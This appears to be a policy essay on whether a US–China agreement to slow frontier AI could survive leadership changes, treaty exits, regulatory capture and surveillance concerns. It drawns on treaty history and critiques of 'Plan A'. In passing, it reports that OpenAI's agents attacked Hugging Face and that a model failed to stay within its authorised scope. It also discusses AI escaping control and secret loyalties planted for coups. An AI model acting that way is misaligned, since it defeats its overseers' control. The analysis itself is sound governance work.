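*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines how bilateral military alliances from 1919 to 2001 fared when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one had. In non-democracies, these changes were associated with abandoning alliances before their scheduled end, but in democracies they had no effect on the probability of an early end.

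Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, again found that democracies were steadier in their alliances, United Nations votes and use of sanctions. In trade, however, a leader with a new coalition made policy change more likely in democracies too. An AI slowdown is a security agreement, but like a trade agreement it costs particular industries money, so the trade finding may be the better guide to how steady Washington would be.

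Democracies may also look reliable because they choose their promises carefully. *Careful Commitments*, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, argues that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking commitments, so they design their agreements with this in mind. Two frightened governments might not take the same care over a slowdown agreement signed in a hurry.

### Four agreements that ended

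The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had the strongest legal form an international agreement can have in the United States. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and the United States left in June 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, but a judge dismissed the case.

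The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment that was not legally binding. Barack Obama had no prospect of winning the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty, since a majority of senators opposed the deal. Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to end it and withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He did not have to give notice. American sanctions were fully back in place within six months, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

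Congress can also undermine a deal without ending it. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, also a political commitment, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two nuclear power reactors and better relations. Weeks later, Republicans who disliked the deal won both houses of Congress. Congress provided too little money for the oil, deliveries ran late, and the United States was slow to lift sanctions. Builders didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, a year before it was due to be finished. North Korea had started a secret uranium programme, and the deal collapsed within months after American officials confronted North Korea about it in October 2002. Both sides had failed to keep their promises, though the plutonium freeze had lasted eight years.

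New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The US Senate had approved it in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. It was to last ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, a step the treaty did not provide for. The suspension came after a year of war in Ukraine, without a change of leader in Moscow.

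All four of these agreements failed, so they can't show how often agreements fail. The missile treaty had 88 votes in the Senate and the Iran deal never had a vote of approval, yet in both cases a president of a different party from his predecessor ended American participation on his own authority. Bush had to wait six months to leave the missile treaty, while the Iran deal had no required waiting period.

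### What a president can undo

| Form of commitment | Who must approve it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice, the president alone |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house | Probably the president, though the laws that implement it stay in force |
| Executive agreement or political commitment | The president | Any later president, often at once |
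| Domestic statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Congress, by the same route, but a president may decline to enforce it |

The US Constitution covers only how to make treaties, so the power to withdraw from them rests more on custom than on its text. *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, concludes that historical practice supports a president's right to withdraw alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, senators challenged him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide the question.

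If Congress wrote the limits on training into American law, they could outlast the agreement, because a president who left the deal would still need Congress to lift them. As Helfer explains in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, leaving a treaty can end a state's international obligations while its domestic ones continue, or the reverse. A statute would make leaving less attractive, but Congress might be reluctant to pass it, since American companies could be left under limits that no longer applied in China.

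Even a statute depends on the president to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it. From January 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he renewed the order several times over the following year while his officials arranged a sale. A president who disliked an AI slowdown could likewise order that its domestic rules not be enforced. American companies could then ignore the deal while the United States formally remained in it.

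American AI policy has changed direction often since 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests. In May 2025 his administration dropped Biden's system for rationing advanced chips among countries, two days before companies had to comply. It also reversed its own policy on chip sales to China twice. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, promised to license them in July, allowed sales of the stronger H200 in December, and tightened the rules again in November 2026.

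Trump's view of a joint limit has also changed. Mint reported that before the September summit he wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." Eight weeks later he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. His position could harden again just as quickly, and a deal that depended on it would need other support before the next president took office.

A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, which means many votes from both parties. Republicans held 53 seats before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and no plausible result could have given either party 67. Friedman adds that a president who wanted a deal would need money from Congress, would face companies' property claims in court, and would depend on state governments that have their own powers over energy and construction.

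The AI industry has prepared for these fights. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target for the midterms was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who favour safeguards. It helps that the industry is divided, but both sides would lobby over a deal that determined how much they could sell.

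Voters are more sympathetic to restraint than the lobbying suggests. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, though there is little polling elsewhere. But the Gallup question did not mention Chinese inspectors or forgone income, and support may not survive a campaign that dwells on both. Majorities in Congress don't guarantee restraint either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing his Justice Department to challenge such laws anyway.

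### Reversal in Beijing

China has no equivalent of a midterm election, a hostile Senate or a lawsuit by legislators. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties and decides whether to end them, but it follows the Communist Party's leaders. Those leaders can therefore make a commitment and hold Chinese companies to it more easily than a US president can with American companies. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

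The same leaders can also change course with little warning. In October 2022, Xi defended China's strict Covid controls at a party congress. Less than two months later, after street protests and with the economy suffering, the government abandoned most of the controls. Foreign governments could see the protests but not the debate within the leadership. If Beijing turned against an AI deal, the first sign might be a delayed visa for an inspector, whereas an American reversal would probably appear first in speeches and budget hearings.

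The Chinese Communist Party's next congress is due in autumn 2027. Xi, who will be 74, could take another term as general secretary, and he has no obvious successor. Officials hoping for promotion at the congress have reason to avoid concessions that make them look weak, so a far-reaching deal before then is less likely. The American presidential campaign begins almost immediately afterward. Plan A's date of 2029 comes after both, when each government would have some years before its next change of leadership.

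A deal that lasted until 2040 would probably outlast Xi, who would be 87 that year. Leeds and colleagues found that non-democracies were more likely to exit early after a change in the leadership's base of support. A successor might depend on the military or on state companies that had lost money under the limits. Such transitions are rare in China, so a few calm years there would be weak evidence that the deal could survive one.

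### Deciding when the limits have done their job

Opponents will find a slowdown easier to attack if nobody can say when it is supposed to end. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, compared the terms of eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including START, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its aim. Most of their exit terms cover states that want to leave before then.

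An AI agreement needs relaxation conditions more than most agreements do, because most supporters of a slowdown eventually want the benefits of advanced AI, whereas nobody hopes to resume building biological weapons once the danger has passed. Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, in his order of importance: whether the condition accurately tracks the danger, leaves each state enough sovereignty, can be verified by the parties, and has a good precedent. The table gives his ratings on the first three.

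| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Companies can prepare to race on that date |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Parties may dispute whether an exit is legitimate |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Safety under limits may not continue without them |
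| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | One essential member could hold up the others |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about it |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | The hardest negotiation comes later |

Preparedness covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with it. It scores highest on accuracy because it concerns the danger itself, but negotiators would have to turn it into something measurable, such as whether skilled attackers can push a model into giving dangerous answers. Finke gives an example of how such a test can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the system's developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments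 that had lifted their limits after the first test would have acted on a false result.

An expert council could make a broader judgement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would require an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work. But one government might care most about unemployment and the other about rogue AI, and either might tolerate more risk than the council. Finke thinks the governments would see letting a council make the final decision as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to sign. He also warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy any condition on paper, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits might stage incidents.

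Finke's solution is to separate the limits from the terms for lifting them. The parties would immediately accept limits for five years, during which an organisation they set up would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding controls to the Montreal Protocol two years later. He reverses the order for AI, putting limits first, because unrestricted development could do too much damage while the parties were still studying it.

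Under Finke's terms, the deal lapses if the two governments disagree, so the one keener to end the limits can do so by refusing every proposal. If the limits continued until both agreed to lift them, the more cautious government could keep them in place by refusing, and an impatient one might never sign. The parties could reduce this problem by loosening the limits in small steps after a failed negotiation instead of removing them all at once.

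### Fixed terms

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date can make a commitment more credible. She was replying to Nyarko (2019), who found in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* that American treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements and took this as a sign of greater commitment. Koremenos objects that many executive agreements disappear from the record because they were meant to be temporary. About 60 percent of the 234 international agreements in her random sample dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and she finds that states facing such uncertainty tend to choose limited durations.

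The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market among producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both groups sign, because each could accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. Members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last. Cooperation lasted for about 25 years through several short agreements.

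A slowdown has the same problem of shifting shares, with China in the position of the African producers. But members of the coffee agreement could try again the year after talks failed and prices fell, whereas if AI talks failed, one side might start a race it could not easily stop. Finke also notes that developers who expected no renewal would use the final years to prepare for faster work, and that a known end date would give lobbyists something to organise around.

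### How much notice

Finke would let a state leave during the fixed term on four months' notice if extraordinary events had occurred. He bases the figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them, so members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one takes twelve. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*.

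This four-month notice period protects members from outsiders better than it protects them from each other. If the United States left to race, China would have only four months to prepare, and building new data centres could take longer. A government could also spend months preparing before it gave notice. If the parties controlled the chip supply well enough to see an outsider's project coming, they would have less need to leave quickly. The treaty could keep the four-month period for withdrawals prompted by an outsider's confirmed project and require a year or more for all others.

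Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty bound its parties only until the end of 1936 and then let any of them leave on two years' notice without giving a reason, a right that Japan used. The better lesson is that parties may accept a long period without exit if they know it will end. Even without a withdrawal clause, international law would let a state seek to leave by arguing that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

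Longer notice can also give the next government a chance to reverse the decision. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. When Trump returned in 2025, the initial lock-in had expired, so he had to wait only one year.

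A longer notice period makes it more likely that a US election will fall before a withdrawal takes effect. If notice came at a random time, a four-month period would have an 8 percent chance of including a presidential election and a 17 percent chance of including a congressional one. A two-year period would have a 50 percent chance of including a presidential election and would always include a congressional one. But a new president who promised to leave will give notice early, and then only a period of almost four years would reach the next presidential election. A shorter period still leaves time to bargain. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended, which opened the way to the Agreed Framework.

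### Giving people a reason to keep the deal

Legislation could slow a president's withdrawal from an AI agreement. In December 2023 Congress prohibited any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and barred spending on an unauthorised exit. Congress could pass a similar rule for an AI agreement and fund the inspectors for several years at a time, so that a single budget dispute could not leave them short of money, as happened with the Agreed Framework. No president has tested the NATO law, and one who did would argue that the Constitution gives him the power to withdraw. Even so, a lawsuit would give China some warning.

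Cross-party support helps most if it continues after the vote. Nearly all of the 88 senators who voted for the missile treaty had left office by the time Bush gave notice of withdrawal. A slowdown agreement could set up a standing group of legislators from both parties with access to inspection reports. These legislators would know something about what the deal was achieving and have some stake in it, but they might also leak the reports or use them to criticise every failure more effectively.

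Voters would need benefits they could see within a few years. Plan A proposes that governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity, such as data centres and robots, and share the proceeds among their citizens. Buteau, in a summary of the plan, treats this dividend as part of how the deal survives, because the public would turn against the deal if a few companies captured the gains. Alaska's experience partly supports this idea. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 1999 about 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to spend part of the fund's earnings on government. Since 2016, however, politicians have repeatedly paid less than the original formula would give.

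Permit auctions might not raise the money for a dividend soon enough. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 billion, nearly as much as private investors now put into American AI in a year. Auctions could raise that much only once automation had become far more valuable. A dividend would also give governments a reason to loosen the limits, because selling more permits would pay for larger cheques.

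The government could direct compensation to the companies and investors with the most to lose. When Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it paid quota holders and growers about $10 billion over ten years, funded by tobacco companies. Payments under a slowdown could stop if the government left the deal, giving recipients a reason to defend it. But many voters would resent paying some of the world's richest companies for work they had not done, and the companies might still expect to earn more from a race.

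Any measure that makes an agreement harder to leave also makes states less willing to sign it. Helfer points out that easy exit encourages states to join and to promise more, but makes them less willing to invest in an agreement their partners may soon abandon. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes long notice periods as a possible compromise, because they let a state leave if conditions change but protect it from a partner's sudden exit.

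Withdrawal terms affect whether a government will sign a deal. Suppose a ten-year deal benefits a government by 10 a year, but there is an even chance that conditions change after five years and it loses 30 a year from then on. If the government can leave on four months' notice, the deal is worth 70 on average. With two years' notice it is worth 45, and with no right to leave it is worth nothing. A government that thought the change more likely than not would refuse to sign without an exit, even though it expected to benefit for the first five years.

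The two governments may want different terms. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger loses more by accepting terms that make exit difficult, so it often asks for an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If Chinese leaders expect China to grow stronger, they could ask for either. Washington could offer to raise China's chip limit faster in return for two years' notice of withdrawal, or it could keep its lead and accept a shorter notice period.

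The governments could also sign a short first agreement that allows early exit only in response to a confirmed outside threat, and then decide whether to renew it. The short term would limit what each side risks by signing, but it would require regular renewal talks, which could fail. The timing of those talks would matter. A five-year term starting in 2029 would end in 2034, an American midterm year, and a two-year extension would end in 2036, during a presidential campaign. A six-year term would end in 2035, when neither country has a national election or a party congress.

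## Dependence on a few leaders, officials and companies

A deal with good terms and wide support could still fail because one important person died, made a mistake or abused their position. Trump and Xi have personally driven the 2026 talks. If those talks led to a slowdown, fairly few officials would decide which AI systems were safe to build, and much of their information would come from the companies that wanted to build them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if governments adopted Plan A, it would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous system they thought was safe. He considers this more likely than the deal breaking down.

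### Talks that run through two leaders

Below Trump and Xi, a few envoys do most of the work. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Bessent is central on the American side because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate with many other agencies that want to take part. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, oversees trade talks with the United States. Asia Society thinks Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could also become important. Cai holds posts on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so a warning about AI from China's internet regulator could reach Xi quickly through him.

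Leaders can make concessions that officials would not dare propose, but someone has to turn them into rules. In Singapore in June 2018, Trump and Kim Jong Un signed a statement committing North Korea to work toward "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", without defining the phrase. Their officials could not agree on what it meant, and the next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal. North Korea kept producing material for bombs throughout. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is just as vague, and a joint limit on AI development would need far more detail.

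Personal diplomacy can also lead to technical mistakes, because few experts take part. In 1971 Henry Kissinger negotiated secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while an official American delegation held separate talks on missile limits. The delegation wanted to include missiles on submarines, but Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States could accept a freeze with or without them. American negotiators took about a year to bring submarine missiles back into the deal. A leader could make a similar mistake with AI by offering to exempt inference, unaware that a finished model can do AI research while it appears to be serving customers.

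An understanding between Trump and Xi may not survive the death of either man. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. If Trump died, Vice President JD Vance would become president at once and could drop anything that existed only as a promise between the two leaders. If Xi died, Chinese officials might avoid commitments until they knew who had replaced him.

Talks can survive a leader's death if enough people are already working on them. Three Soviet leaders died within 28 months. The last, Konstantin Chernenko, died on 10 March 1985, two days before new arms talks with the United States were due to open in Geneva. Both governments had already appointed delegations, and the talks opened on schedule.

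The first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, didn't survive a change of administration in Washington. The State Department post held by one of the officials who helped lead it disappeared too. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing, because both governments sent generalists instead of people from institutions that understood frontier models and had some authority over them. This is only one case, and an administration that disliked its predecessor's AI policy might have closed a better-staffed channel as well. Permanent technical staff would at least have kept the contacts and the files.

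A leader's instability could be as dangerous as a leader's death. Plan A would let each government destroy the other's newer data centres. The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* suggests in a comment below the critique that Beijing might refuse to sign for fear that an unstable American president would destroy China's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out any unusual order from the president. This safeguard was improvised, and its legal standing was doubtful. An AI agreement could instead require a second named official to confirm any order to destroy data centres, which would take little time if the official was always reachable.

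### Expertise in one agency, authority in another

Trump and Xi could agree on a limit and then find that neither government has an agency able to administer it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with power.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
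| Security review | National Security Agency and cyber agencies | State security and public security ministries; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury and State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Final decisions | The president | Xi and the party leadership |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the US government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their advanced models, but they do so voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government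 implemented a new executive order.

Burns's removal points to a problem that would continue under a slowdown. Many of the people best able to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. A government can avoid worrying about their loyalty to a former employer by not hiring them, but it then loses their expertise.

The executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June, encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary. Security agencies would run classified tests, mainly of the models' hacking skills. These tests could miss other dangers, such as a model that helps make biological weapons or escapes its developer's control.

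In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the clearest power over companies because it decides, through its registration system, which generative AI services may operate. Its main concerns are content, data and algorithms. The Foreign Ministry represents China in AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the industry ministry, the security services or the military. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, so it is not a counterpart to CAISI. Several of its members do test models, but one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

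These mismatches can turn a technical question into a political one. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily take as a demand for American technology. Two testing agencies that knew each other's methods might work out a compromise, such as each running the other's tests at home and comparing the results. Diplomats would find such a compromise harder to negotiate, and security officials might veto it.

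Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. Nuclear and biological misuse may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to gain those capabilities and the US Energy Department has relevant experience from testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks on Top Secret systems since April 2024. In October, after Asia Society published its analysis, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton might provide some of the missing coordination, but the talks would then depend on him too.

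### Officials who approve the wrong system

A well-staffed regulator with accurate monitors still has to judge whether a company's safety case is sound. Kokotajlo worries most about the first years of a deal, before regulators have learned the job and outside scientists have had time to study the newly published research. His group puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

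Plan A's appendix on failure modes describes scenarios in which the monitoring works but officials don't act on what they learn. Some regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. Some decision-makers want the project to succeed, so they underestimate its risks and approve a safety case. In one scenario, a leader decides it is time to scale up ahead of everyone else and dares other countries to stop him.

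Deference of this kind has led to deaths in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing played down a new flight-control system that could force the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the plane the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it two days later, after most other countries had acted.

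This supports Plan A's decision to let each country regulate its own companies while other governments watch, because foreign regulators have less reason to protect those companies. But foreign regulators acted only after two crashes, and if an AI system escaped human control, it might be impossible to correct the mistake afterward.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a similar closeness developing in AI. It says most work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry, and that the British and American safety institutes set many testing standards with companies such as Scale AI. Regulators can't simply avoid such cooperation, because it gives them access and knowledge they would otherwise lack, but companies alone should not set the standards for a slowdown.

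Regulators would also have many opportunities to make a mistake. If each approval had a 1 percent chance of letting through a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake would pass 50 percent after 69 approvals. Plan A's guarded data centres might contain some of these systems, but regulators could give too much freedom to a system they wrongly trusted.

John Jerome argues in a forum thread on *AI 2040* that this is the plan's main weakness. Verification produces evidence, but people must decide whether a gap in the compute records is an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project, and whether a rival's ambiguous research result is harmless. Plan A includes many audits but sets no standard of conduct for the people who read them. Jerome wants leaders and regulators to commit in advance to telling the truth even when it hurts them, taking responsibility for their decisions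 and repairing the harm they cause.

Plan A relies on incentives rather than on officials' honesty. A country that broke the deal could lose its newest data centres, which would remove the advantage it had hoped to gain. Jerome accepts that incentives can work against deliberate violations that inspectors can count, but he doubts that they can correct someone who wants to believe that ambiguous evidence is harmless.

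He is probably right, and such a severe penalty might make the problem worse. An official who suspected a violation would know that reporting it could lead both countries to destroy each other's data centres, and so would have a strong reason to look for an innocent explanation. Review by someone with no stake in the decision would do more than a pledge of honesty, which wouldn't help much because people who deceive themselves believe they are telling the truth.

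Some critics expect bad judgement to be hard to fix. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predicts that people working with AIs on alignment will settle on wrong answers, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off from superintelligence, but that people would push ahead anyway. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

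### What companies' promises are worth

Small teams inside the leading companies have most of the expertise in building and testing frontier models. A slowdown would need their help, and the companies' record of restraint is mixed.

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

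The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. A company that ignored it would face no penalty under the accord itself, though it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. How much that risk matters to companies depends on who is president.

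Companies sometimes stop without being forced to. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions must have cost money, and they are better evidence of restraint than a signed commitment. But OpenAI decided for itself what was unsafe, when to stop and when to resume, and a slowdown would have to take at least some of those decisions away from the company.

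Formal authority over a company may not be enough to control it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he was reinstated. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A regulator who tried to remove a popular executive for breaching a slowdown agreement could face the same threat, and the staff might also take their knowledge abroad.

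Chipmakers' leverage over outsiders would help to enforce a deal, but inspectors would also rely on Nvidia's sales records to count chips, and Nvidia earns more when it sells more. A mistake or false entry in those records could mislead both governments. Inspectors could reduce this risk by comparing Nvidia's sales with how many processors TSMC made and how much memory Nvidia's suppliers shipped.

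The US government could try to end its dependence on AI companies by taking them over. A reader of the post announcing *AI 2040* argues that a government convinced of the danger would be unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands, and criticises the plan for not considering this. Nationalisation would make companies' promises less important, but it would also put the most capable AI systems under one government's control, with no independent company able to refuse an order.

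### How a deal could entrench those who run it

Under a slowdown, governments would decide who could own AI chips, train models and use the most capable ones. They would have a good reason for these powers, but a leader could also use them to stay in office illegally.

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or army later used. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

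Replacing employees and soldiers with AI would remove one of the oldest checks on power, their ability to refuse orders. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often avoid breaking the law because their employees might refuse to take part or might tell the public. Most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, but a leader with an automated army would not need to persuade them.

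A slowdown could reduce or increase these dangers. If it let only a few government projects use the strongest models, it would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Plan A would spread frontier AI among companies and countries to prevent this, and its publication rule would let outsiders check AIs for hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo gives the example of a president who secretly orders companies to make their AIs loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. Kokotajlo says transparency would help expose this but would not by itself stop someone determined to become a dictator.

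Companies could become entrenched as well. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* predicts that power will concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners as AI becomes more important to economies and security. Issuing only a few licences during a slowdown would protect the companies that held them from new competitors, and those companies could use the profits to lobby for keeping the rules.

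A commenter on the LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* objects that every plan for sharing power has a close variant in which the organisers keep it for themselves. The commenter thinks the organisers would always prefer that variant, so only a full shutdown could prevent power from concentrating. A defender of Plan A replies that concentration is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less dangerous together than a single dictator.

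Rivalry between the United States and China would provide some protection, since neither wants the other to have AI systems with hidden military loyalties. It would protect their citizens less, because the two governments could easily agree to inspect each other's data centres for forbidden training while ignoring what the other did with AI at home.

### The surveillance objection

The LessWrong critique's main concern about abuse is that monitored computing would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. As its author understands the plan, optical taps would give governments physical access to the unencrypted contents of AI activity. The plan also forecasts that almost all of the economy will run on AI, so these contents could include business plans, political strategy and personal advice.

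Plan A would permit only a little private use. It would allow a small amount of compute with a full privacy guarantee and 100 million H100-equivalents with a probabilistic one. Together these would equal about 0.1 percent of the compute that could operate without any guarantee. The critic adds that nothing enforces even this protection. If a government dropped the privacy rules, the rest of the deal would work just as well, so its rival would have no reason to object.

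Governments have stretched surveillance powers before. From 2006 the US National Security Agency used a law about business records to collect data on nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked documents, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise it. An agency with access to monitored data centres could stretch an unclear rule in the same way, and the treaty would give it a reason to keep this secret.

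In reply to the critique, a Plan A author argues that surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives other than a full shutdown, because fewer people would control frontier AI, with less public scrutiny. The author accepts that the two governments could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but says other plans carry the same risk. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also rejects the idea that controlling compute is authoritarian, and invites critics to suggest better ways to control it.

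A commenter on the critique adds that the US government could already, in theory, monitor conversations with closed models and with open models run on large cloud services. Another replies that the government can currently compel companies to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, whereas Plan A would give it direct access through the hardware. This difference matters because a company can challenge a demand for records in court, but might never learn that someone had used the direct access.

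Plan A may well be better for privacy than an uncontrolled race, but negotiators could still improve its privacy protections. With the data fingerprints that Cankaya and colleagues proposed, inspectors would not have to read everything. Kokotajlo describes a more ambitious system, which nobody has built yet, in which foreign auditors bring a device containing their own AI. The AI searches a data centre's records and reports only whether the operator has broken a rule. The auditors then destroy the device.

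Such a system would protect privacy only if the agreement also restricted which questions the system could answer. Kokotajlo suggests that governments could use similar technology to ask whether a person is a terrorist without seeing the person's data. A repressive government could use it to ask who is organising the opposition. A slowdown treaty could include a short public list of permitted questions, all about training and compute, and require both countries to approve any addition.

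### Sharing responsibility without slowing everything down

A standing joint staff would make the deal less dependent on Trump, Xi or their successors. It would include model testers, engineers and lawyers from both countries. They would serve long terms that did not end with an administration, and could keep records of earlier compromises and warn a leader that a proposed concession would leave a large gap in the agreement. They might also become too attached to the deal and play down its problems, so neither government should rely on them alone to report violations.

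Several independent assessors could catch errors that one would miss. Suppose each assessor misses a dangerous system 20 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, how often the group makes each error depends heavily on how many objections it takes to block a system.

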